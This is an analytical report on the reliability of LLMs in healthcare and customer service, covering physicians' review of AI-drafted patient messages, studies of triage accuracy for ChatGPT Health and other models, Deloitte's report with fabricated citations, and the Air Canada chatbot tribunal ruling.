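The physicians' opinions of the drafts did not reflect how well they had checked them. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% called them safe to use. But only one of the 20 had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had missed an error and sent it to a patient.

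The study has a gap similar to that in Qazi's trial. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. A physician writing alone would be unlikely to make the draft's spelling mistake, but could easily give outdated vaccine advice.

An earlier simulation examined the danger of sending drafts unreviewed. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, announced the results in 2024. GPT-4 invented 100 cancer patients, each with a question, and then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists judged the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and fit to send unedited in 58.3%. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited and 0.6% could lead to death, usually because the draft did not tell the patient to seek care urgently.

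The 7.1% describes the drafts before review, so it doesn't measure how many errors the oncologists would have let through. The 0.6% is also less reliable than it looks. No whole number of drafts out of 100 gives 0.6%, so the percentages must count individual ratings. All four fit a total of 156 ratings, which would mean the risk of death comes from one doctor's opinion of one draft. A current model might well do better on the same questions.

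### A draft anchors the reader

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, even when they would have answered differently on their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. The best evidence for it in the message studies comes from the Boston oncologists, who first answered the questions unaided and later edited GPT-4's drafts. Their edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to their own earlier replies.

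Anchoring may explain why the oncologists often kept GPT-4's educational passages, but they may also have thought that patients would find them useful. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers a pilot where, in live use, physicians sometimes kept a draft's pleasantries but rewrote its substance.

Deliberately planting errors in suggestions lets researchers distinguish anchoring from approval, because nobody approves of a missed blood clot once it is pointed out. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also followed wrong suggestions, which were category scores without any explanatory text, so a suggestion can mislead people without being well written.

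### Fluent text hides omissions

Good prose may make omissions harder to catch. A reader can check a false sentence against what they know, but nothing in the text shows that a question is missing, and a polite, well-organised reply looks complete without it.

Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire measured what drafts leave out. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, sorted the contents of clinicians' replies and LLM drafts into themes. The drafts in this comparison came from three small models (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B) with minimal instructions:

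| Share of replies that contain... | Clinicians | LLM drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The clinicians often asked questions before giving advice, while the models gave advice immediately. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who reported constant nausea. The LLM's reply suggested adjusting her diet to the medicine, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Nothing in the LLM's reply was obviously false, so a hurried reviewer could have approved it. Listing the themes in the prompt raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, so better instructions can partly fix this omission.

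It is well established that LLMs omit things, but less certain that fluent wording makes readers overlook the omissions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. In Biro's simulation, most physicians also missed the misspelt medicine and the old vaccine advice, which were both visible on the page.

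The most relevant data from live use come from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. These were general users, not professionals at work, and the finding is only a correlation. Anthropic notes that users may have checked the result outside the conversation, for instance by running the code.

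### Checking costs the time the tool should save

Checking every claim in a draft against the patient's record may take as long as writing the reply from scratch, so people using a tool bought to save time have a reason to skim. No study here has measured how many more errors people miss when rushed, but several have measured how long the work takes.

LLM drafts save clinicians little time. In one live pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In another, reading and writing times did not change, though clinicians reported less exhaustion. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study that found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out.

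The Dartmouth study tried to estimate how much clinicians would have to edit LLM drafts, but it was an offline test in which nobody edited the drafts. People wrote all 146,000 of the patient-clinician conversations mentioned in its press coverage, and the hospital was not using LLM drafts for live messages. Seegmiller and colleagues used nearly all the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Another LLM compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete.

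The best result came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts based on the themes. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%. The saving depends heavily on what one compares it with. On average, 43% of the clinician's reply was already in Gemini's draft, and 20% of the draft matched the reply. For every 100 sentences that clinicians wanted to send, this means roughly:

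- sentences already in the draft: 43
- sentences still to write: 100 − 43 = 57
- total length of the draft: 43 ÷ 0.20 = 215
- sentences to delete: 215 − 43 = 172

The clinician writes 57 sentences and deletes 172, which makes 229 changes. That is 27% fewer than the 315 it would take to delete the whole draft one sentence at a time and then write the whole reply. The published figure is 26%, and the small difference comes from averaging. But a clinician can also ignore the draft and write all 100 sentences. Compared with that, using the draft means writing 43 fewer sentences but deleting 172, so it saves time only if deleting a sentence, including reading it and deciding whether to keep it, takes less than a quarter as long as writing one.

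This estimate probably understates the drafts' quality, since a good reply can differ from one clinician's wording. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it cut the edits by only 24%, slightly less than the draft from Gemini, the best model, did.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the study's researchers, told Dartmouth that drafts save his colleagues about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. The team has not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing.

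Professionals may also miss errors because they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The study could not test this, since every physician saw the same share of wrong drafts, but the explanation makes sense because time spent checking is harder to justify when checks rarely find anything.

### Fabrications in a government report

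All of these pressures also exist outside medicine. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break benefit rules. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's 237-page review in July 2025. The report cited research papers that do not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

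The department had agreed that Deloitte could use an LLM to analyse computer code, after Deloitte set out the risks in a proposal. The known errors came from more routine work at the end of the project. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to complete and format the footnotes and to shorten a summary of a court case. A model asked to complete a partial citation will readily supply a plausible title and page number, and the result looks like a real footnote.

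Deloitte also wrote in its letter that everyone on the team had been trained on the limits of the technology and the importance of checking outputs against the sources. It said staff had reviewed the output, and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Six weeks later, in a written apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

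If the first statement is right, trained reviewers checked the report and missed the fabrications, as in the simulations. If the second is right, the review did not meet the firm's own rules, and a better one might have caught the fabrications. Both could be true of different parts of the report. Checking whether a cited book exists takes a minute or two, so these errors were far easier to catch than a missing question about pregnancy.

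An outsider caught the fabricated references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote. He told reporters he had alerted the media, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations received a media enquiry in August. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed its use of AI and agreed to a partial refund, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The case shows that fabrications can get past a large professional firm, but not how often they do, because nobody would complain about a report whose readers don't know the literature.

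### From simulations to live work

The seeded-error studies are small simulations, with 44 physicians in one and 20 in the other. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. No patient depended on the answers, which may have made participants less careful than they are at work. But they knew they were in a study, and errors were common enough to give an alert participant many chances to become suspicious. Four in 18 drafts were wrong in one study, and half the recommendations shown to the second group were wrong in the other. The simulations could therefore overstate or understate how often physicians miss errors at work, and nobody has measured the size of these effects.

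Clinicians at work can ignore a draft altogether, and they usually do. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of GPT-4's drafts. At one of these sites, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts that an LLM had written for real messages at Stanford's hospitals between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used 132 of them, or 8.4%. A second LLM found 0.27 errors per used draft, compared with 0.69 per discarded one.

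In total it found 1,025 errors, of which 36 were in drafts that clinicians used. So at most 3.5% of the detected errors could have reached a patient, and fewer if clinicians corrected some before sending. In Biro's simulation the figure was about two-thirds. Most of the protection came from the Stanford clinicians using so few drafts. If they had picked the same number at random, those drafts would have contained 8.4% of the errors. Their choice of drafts cut that share by more than half, to 3.5%.

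It could therefore disappear as the tools improve or managers encourage staff to use them. At the pilot site with the 2.6% figure, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% in a later period, when nurses had joined. Hospitals want staff to use the tools they have paid for, but someone has to check each additional draft properly.

Chen and colleagues also compared the kinds of error in the drafts clinicians used and the drafts they discarded. Clinicians tended to discard drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Subtler omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to notice in fluent text, but the largest such difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages among 132 drafts. An LLM also labelled the errors,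 and its labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages used to check them.

AI scribes are closer to Biro's set-up, because every consultation needs a note and the scribe has already drafted it. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey, included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes. Of these GPs, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% correct nearly all of the documentation, 16% correct a tenth of it or less. The GPs in the last group may have a better scribe or may read less carefully, and a survey of what doctors notice can't show which.

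Counting the errors independently is hard. *One note in three* audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. A claim that doctors catch most scribe errors therefore means little unless it specifies the standard used. Researchers can avoid this problem by seeding errors that nobody would defend.

The best evidence against widespread over-reliance in live use comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers checked whether physicians had copied the LLM's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence against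 direct adoption of the LLM's content. It is good evidence that PreA did not change how these physicians practised, but the notes would also look alike if PreA mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway. This analysis also did not examine separately the cases in which PreA was wrong.

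## How reliably do LLMs judge how urgently a patient needs care?

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, and where. A nurse on a telephone helpline hears a short account of the symptoms and chooses between an ambulance, the emergency department, an appointment and rest at home. People now ask chatbots the same question, and developers have built LLM triage tools for helplines, hospitals and clinic inboxes. These tools can under-triage a case (rate it as less urgent than it is) or over-triage it (rate it as more urgent).

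### Overall accuracy hides missed emergencies

Under-triage can cost a life, while over-triage usually costs a visit. Overall accuracy counts them as equal. Suppose three systems each advise 1,000 callers, of whom 20 have an emergency (all figures are invented):

| System | Emergencies missed (of 20) | Needless emergency visits (of 980) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 95% |
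| B | 1 | 149 | 85% |
| C, which tells everyone to wait | 20 | 0 | 98% |

System A is ten points more accurate than B but misses ten times as many emergencies, and the useless system C has the best score of all. To choose between A and B, a hospital has to decide how many needless visits are as bad as one missed emergency. If that number is w, the total costs are:

- A: 10w + 40
- B: w + 149

B is the better system if w is above about 12. The right value of w depends on the health system. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), an offline test for Nigerian primary care, sets a penalty of 50 for a missed emergency where hospitals can take every referral. For hospitals that are nearly full, it lowers the penalty for a missed emergency and raises the penalty for a needless emergency referral to 8. A needless referral to a nearly full hospital may delay treatment for a patient who needs it.

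Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six LLMs, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on those vignettes and 2% on the callers in the table.

A perfect score on emergencies means little if the test contained few of them. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested message sorting offline, and its four best LLM set-ups never rated a message two or more levels too low. The paper warns that this does not guarantee the same result in live use. Older classifiers made this error at rates of 26.9% to 30.8%, which would fit 7 and 8 cases out of 26. If the LLMs' result also rests on 26 cases, their true error rate could still be above 10%.

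### The ChatGPT Health stress test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it through the ordinary website from 9 to 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode.

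This was an offline test with vignettes. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added test results and vital signs. The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. That made 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter:

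- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct level from published guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were borderline cases where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), choosing C each time. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases in which the patient could have stayed at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

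The 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other five all came from the version of the ketoacidosis scenario with laboratory results. One asthma response described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but still recommended C, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

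A reviewer objected to the small emergency sample, and Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the failures were unambiguous and dangerous. They also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta) on 27 January, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in live use, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. The 16 conditions don't solve this problem because, as the same reviewer pointed out, they mostly left the answers unchanged, so the test contained far fewer than 960 independent cases.

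Only one condition, reassurance from friends or family, had a clear effect. In borderline cases, it raised the share of answers that differed from the usual one from 3.3% to 13.3%. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because the statistical model allows for differences between vignettes.

These changes are limited evidence of danger. Of the 32 answers that changed after reassurance, 30 were still clinically acceptable. Of all 40 changed answers, including 8 that changed without reassurance, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Among clear urgent and emergency cases, the under-triage rate was lower with reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

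Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when the website showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to a suicide helpline. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the vignette also included normal laboratory results. One of the researchers told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the team told reviewers that it had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. The evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently is strong, and it does not depend on where physicians draw the line between C and D.

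### How much did the answer format matter?

OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this format mattered. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios that LLMs had written under a physician's direction. On the asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in free text. Both Claude models were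 right every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that the format, not the models' ability, drove the failures.

The researchers withdrew that general claim in a revised version published later in 2026. This time they used the 60 original vignettes and compared four formats across six models. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free-text answers into letters.

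| Wording of the case | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text made the measured failures more common on these cases, which is the opposite of the March result. Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points between formats, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled.

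Every free-text answer counted as a miss was scored as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no level for same-day care, so this advice received the same letter as an appointment in two days. A physician on the research team considered the sampled answers of this kind safe. That judgment is reasonable for a patient who can take the readings and follows the instructions, but it is one physician's opinion of a few answers.

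The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers work. It used only one of the 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in that condition, so the new rates should be compared with 25% rather than 52%. Because each format produced new answers, the researchers could not separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

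The replication does not clear ChatGPT Health either. In the original test, ChatGPT Health could choose D, which plainly meant the emergency department, but it often chose the letter that meant waiting 24 to 48 hours. Under the same instructions, the six newer models sent every ketoacidosis case to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, which could explain some of the difference, and neither team tested ChatGPT Health in free text. The asthma case without test results remained a problem in both studies. Most models rated it below D in every format, though the physician who reviewed the replication's answers doubted that D was the only defensible level for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

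Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. A peer reviewer had raised a similar objection to their paper and suggested letting the chatbot answer in free text. The team kept the letter answers because they made scoring reproducible, but added to the paper that free text might produce more hedged advice. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

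### Most other errors are over-triage

A larger vignette test found far fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 psychiatric cases to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergency cases (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). They made 786 errors across all cases, and in 97% of these they overestimated the urgency. When the models missed an emergency, their explanations often mentioned severe deterioration but noted that the patient was not actively suicidal or violent.

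Each case came as a single message of about 560 words that contained every fact needed for the decision. In this respect the cases were easier than real ones, because someone in a psychiatric crisis is unlikely to write such a long and complete message.

The models' confidence ratings were "high" in 96% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies, so they would not have helped anyone find the errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores were no more useful in Ramaswamy's test, after the researchers adjusted for how hard each vignette was. A clinic therefore can't rely on sending a nurse only the cases where the model's stated confidence is low.

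Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three made this error, but the samples are small, so their ranking is less certain.

Over-triage is easier to reduce. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested LLMs on telephone intake notes. When asked directly, the models over-triaged up to 50% of one subset of cases. The researchers then built a system in which the LLM selects one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and works through its questions. This system over-triaged at most 2% of the same subset, and under-triage stayed low. The researchers work for the company that developed the system, and this too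 was an offline test.

### When the evidence arrives one turn at a time

A vignette gives the model all the facts at once, whereas a triage nurse starts with a complaint such as "my stomach hurts" and has to find out the rest. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read triage conversations in stages. The models rated urgency at five points in each conversation on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which many hospitals use. LLMs had generated 425 of the conversations from patient records, and emergency clinicians had written the other 50.

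The researchers measured agreement with the correct level by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Like accuracy, weighted kappa doesn't show whether errors are under-triage or over-triage, because it penalises both equally.

When the models read complete patient records, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They all scored lower on conversations, and reading more of a conversation barely helped. To find out why, Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' agreement throughout the conversation, while removing later turns made almost no difference.

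When asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, so the models had not simply overlooked the later facts. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on.

In another experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before deciding. Most decided between a quarter and halfway through, while three clinicians usually waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored 0.89 to 0.94 and the best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295.

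The real gap may be smaller, because those 50 conversations may have contained cues that real patients don't give. LLMs wrote them from cases with a known urgency level, and the clinicians agreed with that level far more closely than clinicians usually agree with each other. The models also ran without extended reasoning, although turning it on in the main experiment improved only one of the six models, and only slightly.

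Srirag's models read a conversation that someone else had conducted, so the experiment could not show whether they would ask the right questions themselves. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, 37% of free-text answers included a question to the patient, which nobody answered. *ELICITED* (2026) tests how well models ask questions by having each one interview a simulated patient and counting the relevant facts it obtains.

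### Comparisons with physicians and nurses

Human triage is far from perfect. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency level as a physician in 53% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 47% for Grok 3. A hospital that expects an LLM to triage perfectly could therefore reject one that is better than its current practice.

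LLMs and physicians can have similar average accuracy but differ in how consistent their judgments are. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

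The researchers then rewrote the cases, changing the patient's gender or making the tone more emotional or more uncertain. A more colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points. Because some rewrites might have accidentally changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Across all the rewrites of these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way makes the physicians look consistent, so the models' losses are more informative than the gap between the models and the physicians. These models may give different advice to patients who describe the same chest pain differently, but the study did not include newer models.

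### Tests on stored emergency records

Most triage studies that describe their data as "real-world" test LLMs offline. Researchers give an LLM the notes from past emergency visits and compare its urgency rating with the one a nurse or physician gave at the time.

Their reliability varies widely. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reached a weighted kappa of about 0.47 and matched the physicians' rating in 62% of cases. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* used 16,107 walk-in patients at a German hospital and found kappa values from 0.18 to 0.75. In repeat tests, the ratings varied substantially for 23% of cases.

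The German study's best result came from instructions that led the model through the triage scale step by step, and the paper concludes that this mattered more than the choice of model. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested a system that looked up guidelines and similar past cases before rating each patient. The system agreed with expert nurses' ratings about as well as the nurses agreed with each other, roughly halved over-triage compared with a plain LLM, and kept under-triage very low. These findings and the telephone-triage result are fairly good evidence that a structured procedure improves LLM triage, at least offline.

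Stored records make the task easier than live triage because a professional has already asked the questions and written down the relevant answers. Srirag and colleagues measured this advantage by comparing records with conversations. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* avoided the problem by using the real conversations, but it left out the two most urgent levels and so could not measure how often the models miss the most critical patients.

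The nurses' ratings that most of these studies treat as correct may also be wrong. If a nurse rated a patient as less urgent than they were and the LLM did the same, the LLM is scored as correct. Emergency department records also include only people who came, so they omit anyone a public chatbot persuaded to stay away, which is the most dangerous error such a chatbot can make.

### What is known from live use?

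*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the largest randomised trial of an LLM that interviews patients before they see a doctor. Tao and colleagues tested the chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China. PreA, which ran on a small GPT-4-generation model from OpenAI, asked patients about their symptoms, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a referral report for the specialist. They assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

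Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. The reduction falls to about 24% when the time specialists spent reading reports is included, because they took longer over PreA's (0.25 minutes against 0.07). Patients also spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. They found it easier to communicate with their doctor afterwards, and specialists rated the reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual ones. The usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been an improvement.

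None of the PreA trial's main outcomes concerned urgency. The patients were already at the hospital, and all saw a specialist who could correct PreA's mistakes. The trial is good evidence that an LLM can take a useful history in a busy clinic, but it can't show whether the same LLM could safely tell people to stay at home. The AI Consult trial in Kenya has a similar limitation, because a clinical officer saw every patient.

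Public symptom checkers are closer to that situation. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website run by the company Infermedica, between January and August 2025. Visitors chose between an older questionnaire and an LLM-based conversation, so differences between the two groups may reflect who preferred a conversation. The study recorded the advice visitors received and what they said they would do next, but not what was wrong with them, so it can't show how often the advice was right.

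This gap is common. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on how people respond to chatbots' triage advice mostly measures what they say they will do, rather than whether they seek care. Stated intentions are a poor substitute because people may misunderstand the advice or change their minds. An Oxford trial with 1,298 members of the public suggests that people also struggle to give a chatbot the right information. The tests described above for nurse lines and message sorting were both offline.

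Missed emergencies are also hard to count because they are rare. If 2% of a tool's users have an emergency and the tool misses 5% of those emergencies, it misses one per 1,000 users. At that rate, there would have been one or two missed emergencies among the 1,380 patients who used PreA. There would have been about 117 in Symptomate's sessions, but researchers could find them only by contacting users afterwards or checking hospital and death records.

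## What has gone wrong in customer service?

In the clinical trials described above, a professional saw every patient, but a company's chatbot usually answers customers directly. Customers may buy a ticket or cancel a subscription because of its answers. Firms have also cut the staff who used to answer customers, relying on these systems instead. The evidence comes mostly from one tribunal ruling, press reports and the firms' own statements.

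### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced rates for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, which *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) quotes from Moffatt's screenshot, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

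Moffatt bought a flight for the next day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a return flight for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had estimated by phone that each flight would cost about $380 at the bereavement rate, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for it. Moffatt applied on 17 November, after the first flight but before the second, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised that Air Canada would look at updating it, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

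Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim has five parts:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
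| The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the information | Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong |
| Moffatt lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

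Air Canada argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers said the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

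The airline's other arguments also failed. It pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of a site against another. It cited its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Press reports often give $880, which is roughly what Moffatt had claimed.

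It is not known whether the chatbot was an LLM, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies had put an LLM in front of customers, so it was more likely an older program that picks from prewritten replies. If so, an employee probably wrote the wrong reply, and the case is a poor example of fabrication. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, nevertheless says the chatbot made up a refund policy, and the case regularly appears in lists of LLM errors.

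### Are firms liable for what an LLM tells customers?

The uncertainty about the software matters less legally, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court but describes the ruling as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, but few seem likely to accept that a chatbot is responsible for its own mistakes, since it has no money and nobody can sue it.

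Negligence is harder to judge when a chatbot uses an LLM, because an LLM can give a wrong reply even when all the company's documents are correct. A firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence of such testing, and Rivers did not have to decide how much would have been enough.

A firm could also try to protect itself with a disclaimer or a contract term. Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline did not produce the contract, so the ruling gives little indication of whether a well-documented defence would succeed. The customer's reliance on the chatbot must also be reasonable. A customer who tricked a chatbot into offering a free flight would have a much weaker case than Moffatt, who received a plausible answer to an ordinary question.

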